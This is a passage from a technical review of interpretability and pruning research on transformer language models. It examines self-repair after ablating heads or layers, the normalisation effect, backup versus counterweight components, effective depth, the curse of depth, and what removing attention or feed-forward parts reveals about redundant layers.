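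In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 18. The attention part of layer 20 then contributed substantially more, while the other attention parts hardly changed. Several late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less. The researchers call this normal lowering "erasure". Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later network responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

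At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the later components together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The balance between these components changed with depth, and after ablations at layer 23, almost all of the response came from the feed-forward networks erasing less.

The paper also reports that compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance at layer 23, which means that the size of the lost direct effect predicted the size of the response very well. The figure doesn't measure how much of the loss was repaired. If later components always restored exactly a tenth of the loss, the explained variance would still be 100 per cent. In every layer after the thirteenth, the fitted response was smaller than the loss, so repair was incomplete on average.

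Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout cannot be a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes accidentally damage components, which would favour networks that still work without them, but they did not test this.

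### Repair on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda used general text when they ablated individual heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, with a million tokens for most of the smaller models. For each head, they looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, an effect known as self-repair.

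The amount of compensation varied widely from head to head and token to token. On some tokens, it more than made up for the loss, and the correct token's logit rose. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to the drop in the logit. So no fixed correction factor could turn the damage from removing a component into an estimate of its contribution.

Much of the response in the last feed-forward network came from a small number of neurons. When one head in layer 30 of Llama-7B was ablated, the most helpful of the network's 11,008 neurons made up for 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. Most of these top neurons were erasing less, but different neurons responded on different prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

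Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many layers refine a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. If one head doesn't perform an operation, the information that triggers it stays in the stream, and a later head with the same ability can perform it instead. When the researchers gave GPT-2's backup heads the state that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names. But the model did not seem to repair some basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, so the hypothesis probably covers only some of what layers do.

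### Normalisation can produce repair by itself

A logit can partly recover even if no later head or neuron changes its output. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final state vector by a scale proportional to the vector's length. An ablation usually changes that length, and so changes every logit.

Write r for the final state, u for the direction that raises the chosen token's logit, and h for the change in the ablated head's output. In the simplest case, no other component responds. Before and after the ablation,

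logit = (r · u) / S

logit' = ((r + h) · u) / S'

The change in the head's direct effect is calculated with the original scale, so ΔDE = (h · u) / S. Replacing r · u with S × logit and h · u with S × ΔDE gives

logit' = (S/S') × (logit + ΔDE)

and subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the state becomes slightly shorter, so that S/S' = 1.02. Then

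Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

The self-repair is −0.21 + 0.50 = 0.29, or 58 per cent of the loss. A 2 per cent change in the scale is enough to produce this because the scale multiplies the entire logit, which is 30 times as large as the lost effect.

This kind of repair restores much less of the right token's lead over other answers. Suppose a competing token has a logit of 13 and the ablated head did not affect it. The right token's lead was 2.00 and would fall to 1.50 without rescaling. With rescaling it becomes 1.02 × (14.5 − 13) = 1.53, so normalisation repairs 0.03 of the lost 0.50, or 6 per cent. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes which token ranks first, so this final rescaling cannot by itself keep a multiple-choice answer right when the model scores single letters.

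A ratio above 1 is common because a head that supports a confident prediction often writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the state. Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91 per cent of them with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Removing a layer is zero ablation, and *Prune&Comp* found that every layer of two LLaMA models lengthens the state. Removing a layer should therefore also tend to give a ratio above 1, unless the remaining layers lengthen the state again.

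On average across models and layers, normalisation made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda present this as a rough indication. They used only the tokens where the head mattered most, and they set shares below zero to zero and shares above 100 per cent to 100. The paper sometimes calls the figure a share of self-repair, but the calculation in its appendix gives a share of the direct effect.

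### Does the response exist before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the "backup" response is already at work in the intact model, although the name suggests a component that waits until another fails. In their account, some later components continually oppose an earlier one. Ablating the earlier component removes the signal they oppose, so they stop opposing it, which looks like repair.

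A single deletion cannot distinguish this from a component that switches on, because it compares only two conditions. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal gradually. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict.

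They then set a core neuron's activation to chosen values and described each value v as a dose:

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a')

Here a is the neuron's activation on the statement, a' is its activation on the opposite statement, and m is their midpoint. The dose is +1 in the intact model, −1 when the neuron has its activation from the opposite statement, and 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron supports neither verdict.

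Zero ablation does not generally set the activation to the midpoint. If the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4, and setting the activation to zero gives a dose of 2(0 − 4)/(6 − 2) = −2. That pushes the signal past its value on the false statement, so the ablation does more than remove information. Mean ablation sets the activation near the midpoint on average if the reference texts are balanced, but it can be far off on individual pairs.

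For each later component r, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much it contributed to the right verdict at each dose. They fitted a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The intercept, own_r, is the component's contribution at the midpoint, and the slope, γ_r, is how strongly it responds to the core. Components with a negative slope are counterweights, and those with a positive slope are relays. For one neuron in layer 23 of Llama-3-8B, the fitted intercept is −0.015 and the slope is −0.032. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, the neuron contributes −0.047, which works against the right verdict. It contributes −0.015 at a dose of 0 and +0.017 at a dose of −1, so it goes from opposing the right verdict to supporting it without switching on at any point.

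The later components in the study were neurons and similar fixed directions in which attention or feed-forward parts write. Of the 81 that the core could influence, Ahmad and colleagues count 68 as following the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. They selected components whose weights connect them to words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for the whole model. The count is also only indirect evidence for a straight line, because a component qualified if its slope was reliably different from zero, and one that switched on abruptly could also meet that test.

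Better evidence comes from doses of +0.5 and −0.5, which the researchers left out of the fit. The fitted lines predicted the responses at these doses with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. This favours a gradual response, although other smooth curves might fit equally well. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses levelled off.

The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small with the sentences about two people, taking two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads that the core could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head in layer 10 had the steepest slope, about seven times the next steepest. Earlier work had classed five of the seven as backups, but two other backup heads showed no measurable response.

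The gradual account also fits results from Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. GPT-2's eight backup heads together were already helping in the intact model, where they added 0.57 to the right name's lead. After the loss of the name movers, they added 1.68. But Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some components in other settings may be inactive until an ablation, and their experiments do not rule this out.

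### Two estimates of the normalisation effect

Ahmad and colleagues report that normalisation explains at most 4.5 per cent of the changes they checked. Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent figure for normalisation measures something different.

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | General text | True-or-false questions |
| Intervention | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Move one or two neurons towards, or past, their value on the opposite statement |
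| Outcome | Logit of the correct next token | Change in one later neuron's contribution to the gap between "true" and "false" |
| Share due to normalisation | About 30 per cent of the ablated head's direct effect | At most 4.5 per cent of the change |

The change of scale multiplies the whole logit in the first study, but only the contribution of one later neuron in the second. If the scale ratio is g and the neuron originally contributes E, rescaling alone changes that contribution by (g − 1) × E. For a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B with E = −2.86 and g = 0.89, rescaling alone would change the contribution by about 0.31, which is 4.5 per cent of the observed change of 6.94.

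Deleting an output also usually shortens the state, while replacing it with an opposite signal may not, and a large opposite signal can lengthen it. In the Qwen example, the ratio was below 1, so rescaling shrank the logits.

The bound comes from one example neuron in each of three models, with 50 pairs of statements per model. Ahmad and colleagues say it does not apply to deletion. Rushing and Nanda's result is therefore the better guide to layer removal, though it concerns single heads rather than whole layers.

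When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2's name mover heads, the backup heads became more important. About 80 per cent of that increase remained when they froze the normalisation to hold the scale fixed, so most of the backup response in this circuit came from the heads themselves.

### Why the disagreement does not rescue the inference

The damage from removing a component can be much smaller than the component's contribution, whether later components switch on or stop opposing it. Suppose component P adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit. In the invented numbers below, a later component Q is either a pure backup, which adds 0.7 only when P is missing, or a pure counterweight, which subtracts 0.7 only when P is present.

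| Combined contribution of P and Q | Q is a backup | Q is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Without P | 0.7 | 0 |
| Without Q | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Without both | 0 | 0 |

Removing P lowers the logit by 0.3 in both cases. Since P was contributing 1.0, the self-repair is 0.7 in both. Someone who saw only the 0.3 drop could not tell the two cases apart, and would be wrong in both cases to conclude that P had contributed only 0.3.

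The drop means something different in each case. With a backup, P was supplying the entire effect, so the drop understates its contribution to the intact model. With a counterweight, 0.3 is P's true net effect on the output, because Q was cancelling the rest. If Q cancelled everything, removing P would not change the output, even though P was active in the sense used here, since Q was responding to it.

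Repair is usually partial, so removing an important component should still tend to cause some damage that researchers can measure in the logits, as Rushing and Nanda argue in defence of ablation studies. A benchmark that records only right and wrong answers can fail to register this damage. In Gong and colleagues' test, removing the three name movers reduced the right name's average lead over the wrong one from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. At those values, the right name falls from about 13 times as probable as the wrong one to about 10 times, so it still ranks first and the answer is still marked right.

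### Removing components together

Removing components one at a time is a poor way to find those that can replace each other. In Wang and colleagues' example of two identical circuits, removing either one does no harm, but removing both makes the model fail.

In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 still performed the naming task well after they removed any one of its feed-forward networks except the first. When they removed all the networks after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The networks may compensate for one another, or many small losses may have added up. Either way, the single removals did not show that the later networks were unnecessary.

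The damage that single removals miss is

interaction = damage from removing A and B − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

A positive interaction means A matters more when B is missing. In the table above, the interaction is 0.7 whether Q is a backup or a counterweight. Removing Q alone distinguishes the two cases, because the logit stays the same if Q is a backup and rises if Q is a counterweight.

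Gong and colleagues used this idea to search for backups systematically. They measured the effect of ablating each head in the intact model, then again after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much their effect had grown. In random pairs of one known backup and one other head, this method ranked the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any test that examines components one at a time in the intact model.

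Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This could have happened simply because a larger intervention disrupts the model more. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage and output change their removal caused. Removing those sets did not reveal the backups, which ranked below the average head, so the backups' response was specific to the name movers.

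The same approach could work for whole layers. A researcher would remove one layer, then test each remaining layer as a second removal, comparing the damage it adds with the damage from removing it alone from the intact model. A 32-layer model has only 496 pairs of layers but more than 10 million sets of eight, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

Layers do seem to interact, since Su and colleagues found that selecting layers by their separate effects could produce a far worse model than the best joint choice. Backup could explain this, but the mismatches from several deletions may also do more harm together than separately. A study of layers would need controls like the matched sets of heads to tell these explanations apart.

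### From single tokens to whole layers

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for whole layers. It compares the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two such vectors have the same length, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart did not show this opposition, nor did any neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or the Phi models.

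To test whether a layer responds to the previous layer's output, the researchers changed the strength of that output in the next layer's input. The next layer opposed the output more strongly when it was doubled and less when it was weakened, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they took the output away completely, the next layer instead wrote partly in the same direction as the missing output. The next layer receives this same input when the previous layer is removed, so the reversal suggests that a neighbouring layer can replace some of what is missing.

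The cosine measures only the direction of the response, not how much of the missing output it restores or whether that part helps the model's answers. The reversal was strongest in early layers, and the usual opposition occurred mainly in the first two-thirds of the stack. Pruning methods, however, often remove deeper layers. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing the output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the reversal may have a different cause from the opposition.

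Pruning can also remove the components that could have compensated. In the Chinchilla example, the attention part of layer 20 responded to an ablation in layer 18. Deleting a block that contained both layers would remove both the original contribution and its replacement. Layers near the end of the stack also have few layers after them that could make up for their loss. Self-repair therefore better explains why a model survives losing one middle layer than why it survives losing a long deep block.

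The experiments on heads and neurons measure the logit of one token, or the difference between the logits of a few tokens. Later layers may restore that logit without restoring other information that the removed layer supplied, a possibility that McGrath and colleagues leave open. A model writing a longer answer, such as a solution to a problem, needs the right information at each step, and repair that varies from token to token may fail at some steps.

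None of the main results in these studies measures how much of a pruned model's benchmark score depends on self-repair. Gong and colleagues come closest, on the naming task. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight known backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, so the heads could not respond to the removal. Removing the name movers had reduced the right name's lead by 0.28, and freezing the backups reduced it by another 0.57. The backups had therefore been offsetting about two-thirds of a loss of 0.85.

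A researcher could apply the same method to a benchmark by removing a layer and running the questions twice, once with the later layers computing normally and once with their outputs frozen at the intact model's values. Freezing blocks changes in the later layers that lower the score as well as changes that raise it, so the difference between the two scores would show their net effect. To estimate the repair alone, the researcher would have to freeze later components separately or in small groups to find which ones help.

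## Is there evidence that some layers really do little?

Some layers may still do little, even though insensitive tests, poor similarity scores and self-repair weaken the argument that a removable layer does nothing. The best evidence for underused layers comes from experiments that trace what a layer changes inside the model, or that train models of different depths and designs.

### What later layers take from a layer

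Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, while it processed ten GSM8K problems. They then measured how much each later layer's output changed. If layer l adds f_l(x_l) in the intact model and f_l(x'_l) after the skip, the measure is

|f_l(x'_l) − f_l(x_l)| / |f_l(x_l)|

They kept the largest value over all token positions and problems, so that a layer that matters only occasionally would still show up.

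Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the output of later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less. A second version of the test skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on the positions after it. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on those positions, apart from a few at the very top.

Nearly all layers mattered, however, for the token the model was predicting at the current position. Skipping one late layer changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping one early layer usually did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly refines the next-token prediction, with each layer working largely independently of the others. They consider this wasteful because most uses of a model depend only on the few most probable tokens.

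The result also limits how much self-repair can explain why models survive losing late layers. A later layer can compensate for a missing one only by changing its own output, and in the second half of the model those changes were small. They may still have mattered, since the measure records the size of a change but not its direction. Qwen 3 32B didn't fit the pattern. Its early layers seemed to work independently, and information from earlier tokens came together only around layer 40.

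The same paper compares two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model. They infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. If it used its extra layers for new computations, its later states should have been hard to predict from the smaller model.

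This is suggestive, but two models that both gradually turn a token into a prediction would probably match in this order anyway. The error is also averaged over the whole state, so the maps could miss a small new component that matters a lot. Csordás and colleagues tested only one pair of models and say the result needs checking on others. They also found that among 132 models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones scored higher even after allowing for width. Extra layers may therefore be useful, even if they are inefficient.

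### Where does the useful depth end?

A follow-up by Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to put a number on the point where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. It covers Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and defines this "effective depth" in three ways:

- the layer where the average layer output stops opposing the residual stream and starts reinforcing it
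- the layer where the KL divergence between an early prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the overlap between the five top-ranked tokens of the early and final predictions first exceeds 0.3

The early predictions come from the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state. The table gives the effective depth on GSM8K as a percentage of all layers.

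| Model | Direction of output | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61 | 82 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43 | 86 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65 | 85 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73 | 91 | 94 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio of effective depth to total depth stays roughly the same as models grow, and that neither harder problems nor training for long reasoning increases it. But the share of layers beyond the effective depth of the 32-billion-parameter model is 27 per cent by one definition and 6 per cent by another. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the effective depth by the KL definition is layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME problems. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable, especially the two that use the logit lens.

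At an overlap threshold of 0.3, fewer than two of the five leading tokens match the final ones on average. The remaining layers therefore still replace most of the list.

### The curse of depth

Csordás and colleagues describe underuse, and Sun and colleagues offer a cause for it. They define the curse of depth as deeper layers contributing "significantly less (but not nothing)" to learning and representation, and they blame the position of the normalisation step. Most current models normalise the input to each computation but leave the residual stream itself alone (Pre-LN):

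x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l( norm(x_l) )

The original transformer normalised the sum instead (Post-LN):

x_(l+1) = norm( x_l + f_l(x_l) )

With Pre-LN, the stream keeps growing, while each layer receives an input of roughly constant size. A change in the stream therefore makes less and less difference to what a layer adds. In a one-dimensional simplification, the derivative of a layer's output state with respect to its input state is

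1 + a/σ

where a is the layer's sensitivity to its normalised input and σ is the typical size of the stream's values. If a is 2, the derivative is 2 when σ is 2, but only 1.1 when σ is 20. As σ grows, the derivative approaches 1, or the identity matrix for a vector. Sun and colleagues found this in Llama2-7B, where the derivatives of late layers were close to the identity.

A layer can have a derivative near the identity and still change its input substantially. For example, a layer that adds the same large vector to every state has exactly the identity as its derivative, but removing it could still do serious harm. The mathematical argument also assumes independent, normally distributed states and weights, which training does not produce. Its strongest conclusion, that very deep layers behave almost as identity maps, applies when the variance of the stream grows exponentially, which is the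 upper limit in the paper's analysis. The lower limit is linear growth.

To isolate the effect of normalisation, Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalised. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any layer after the first hardly affected accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In the Post-LN model, the late layers mattered most. The design is good, but ARC-Easy is a weak test for such small models. Even after further training, a Pre-LN model nearly twice the size scored only 40 per cent, while guessing would score about 25 per cent.

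Their proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. It lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model from 17.02 to 15.71. This is better evidence of underuse than a removal test, because it shows that a model with the same number of layers could have predicted text better. It does not establish that the late layers produced the gain. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied three measures of depth use to models with LayerNorm Scaling and found no improvement over ordinary models. The scaling seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers.

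In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Pre-LN models of four depths and replaced each layer in turn with the linear map that best approximated it. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10 per cent.

| Layers | Effective | Low-effect | Perplexity of intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
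| 16 | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

The 32-layer model has 20 more layers than the 12-layer model but only 6 more effective ones. (The paper's text gives a lower share of effective layers for the 12-layer model, 75 per cent.) The returns on depth were small, since perplexity fell by only 0.25 while parameters rose 2.6-fold. But a 10 per cent rise in loss is a lenient threshold for calling a layer low-effect. It would take the 32-layer model's perplexity from 13.47 to about 17.5, so a layer could lower perplexity by far more than the extra 20 layers did together and still count as low-effect. A linear map can also be useful, but a layer that mostly acts as one counts as low-effect here too.

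### When deeper layers matter more

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which layers are redundant. They removed single layers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct, which have 80 layers each, and measured perplexity on C4 web text. Removing the first layer broke the models, raising perplexity above 10,000. Beyond the first few layers, removing deeper layers did more damage. They found the same pattern in two models they trained themselves, one with Pre-LN and one with their own variant of Post-LN, and concluded that shallow layers are more redundant and deep ones "increasingly pivotal".

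The disagreement most likely comes from the use of different metrics. Normalisation cannot explain it, because both open models and one of the trained ones use Pre-LN. Sun and colleagues scored large Pre-LN models on MMLU, which depends only on how a model ranks four answer letters. Chen and Wei used perplexity, which responds to any change in the probability of the next token. If late layers mainly refine that probability, as Csordás and colleagues argue, removing them should raise perplexity but often leave the ranking unchanged. The same conflict appeared in Su and colleagues' pruned models, where deep layers looked dispensable by MMLU and middle layers by perplexity.

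The growth of the residual stream may also play a part. Csordás and colleagues observed that layer outputs in Llama 3.1 70B grow with depth, though more slowly than the stream. A late layer can therefore change its input by a smaller proportion than an early layer does and still add more to the final state, from which the model computes its prediction.

Some of the greater damage from deleting later layers may reflect weaker self-repair, since few layers remain after them to compensate. An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that deleting any single layer except the first causes a "nearly imperceptible" rise in perplexity.

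Chen and Wei's training experiments support a milder form of the curse of depth. With a budget of 3 billion parameters, a narrow Pre-LN model with 256 layers averaged 52.3 on 14 tests, and a model twice as wide with 64 layers averaged 52.2. (Their own counts are 512 and 128, because they count the attention and feed-forward parts separately.) If most layers of the deep model had done nothing, it should have scored clearly lower than the wide one. But their Post-LN variant scored 55.5 with the same depth and budget as the deep model, so the Pre-LN design was not making full use of its layers.

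At extreme depths, extra layers may stop helping. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that Pre-LN models stopped improving beyond 256 layers and got worse at 512, although the 512-layer result comes from a single training run. Chen and Wei's Pre-LN models, however, improved from an average score of 54.3 at 256 layers to 57.9 at 512. Most models in pruning studies are much shallower, with 32 to 80 layers.

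### Removing only the attention parts

Even if few whole layers are idle, one part of a layer might be. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the attention parts of LLaMA-3-70B. The model ran 43.4 per cent faster and lost only 1.8 per cent of its performance. Removing feed-forward networks was far more harmful. In an earlier version of the study, *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024), removing 8 of the 32 attention parts from the smaller Llama-3-8B lowered its average score from 67.6 to 67.4, but removing 16 lowered it to 55.4.

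The Llama-3-8B averages cover only four tests, all multiple-choice, so they share the weaknesses of other benchmark evidence. He and colleagues attribute the redundancy to attention that focuses on few tokens, to token states that have become too similar, and to the small size of what attention adds to the stream. They found the redundancy throughout training and even in models with random weights. A random model has no abilities to lose, so redundancy there can only mean that attention barely changes the state. This suggests that the small changes come partly from the architecture. A small change is therefore poor evidence that an attention part learned nothing useful in training.

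Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, applied the same removal method to a different task, dense retrieval. A dense retriever turns a whole text into a single vector, so that a search engine can find documents whose vectors resemble the query's. Lei and colleagues pruned E5-Mistral, a retriever made from Mistral-7B, without retraining it, and scored the quality of its rankings from 0 to 100 on 13 search datasets. The table shows their results alongside those of He and colleagues for Mistral-7B itself.

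| Removed | Mistral-7B, average of eight tests | E5-Mistral, search quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.3 | 59.1 |
| 8 attention parts | 69.8 | 54.3 |
| 8 feed-forward networks | 53.4 | 57.2 |
| 8 whole layers | 58.6 | 23.8 |

Attention mattered more than the feed-forward networks in the retriever, the reverse of the language model. Removing eight attention parts lowered the language model's score by less than 1 per cent and the retriever's by 8 per cent, while removing eight feed-forward networks lowered them by 24 and 3 per cent. With 16 attention parts removed, the retriever's score fell to 2.7. This may not be specific to retrieval, since Llama-3-8B's score also dropped a great deal when 16 were removed.

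Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, since a language model can often predict the next token from nearby text, while a retriever has to represent the meaning of the whole text in one vector. But E5-Mistral also went through further training, which changed its weights, so the task may not account for the entire reversal.

When Mistral-7B was pruned before it was trained for retrieval, most of the differences disappeared. The full model scored 56.1, the model without 16 attention parts scored 53.7, and the model without its last 16 layers scored 53.0. So half of the model was largely replaceable for search. This fits the view that late layers mostly refine next-token predictions, which a retriever does not need to make.

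### When removal raises a score

In several of these experiments, a score rose after a removal. Sun and colleagues report small gains on MMLU from removing some deep layers. Removing four of Llama-2-13B's attention parts raised its average from 68.2 to 68.5, and removing eight of E5-Mistral's feed-forward networks raised its score on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, from 88.3 to 89.6.

Many such gains are probably due to chance. Most of the rise in Llama-2-13B's average came from RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the score rose from 65.0 to 67.9. The usual version of RTE has only 277 questions, so the standard error of a single score is about 2.9 points. Anyone who tries many removals on many tests will find some gains of this size.

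If removing part of a model also raised its score on new questions, that would mean the part had been making right answers less likely on that task, though it could still be useful elsewhere. For example, the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 improves predictions on ordinary text but lowers the right name's logit in the sentences about two people. Removal can also make a model more likely to give one answer, such as "yes", whatever the question, which raises the score if the intact model chose that answer too rarely. In either case the part was active, because removing it changed the answers.

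### Inactive, dispensable or replaceable?

None of these results shows that a whole layer is inactive. The closest is the finding that layers in the second half of the model hardly affect later tokens, but those layers do affect the current token. The table sorts the main results by the three meanings of "does nothing".

| Result | Inactive? | Dispensable for a task? | Replaceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
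| Second-half layers (Csordás and colleagues) | No, they change the current prediction | Not tested | Not tested |
| Layers beyond the effective depth (Hu and colleagues) | No, they still change the leading tokens | Not tested | Not tested |
| Late Pre-LN layers (Sun and colleagues) | No, they contribute less | Many are, for MMLU | Not tested |
| 14 of 32 layers (Muhtar and colleagues) | Not shown | Not tested | Roughly, one at a time, by a linear map |
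| Late layers of 80-layer models (Chen and Wei) | No | No, for predicting web text | Not tested |
| Half the attention parts of a 70B model (He and colleagues) | Not shown | Nearly, for the average of the tests used | Not tested |
| Half the attention parts of a 7B retriever (Lei and colleagues) | No | No, for search | Largely, if training follows pruning |
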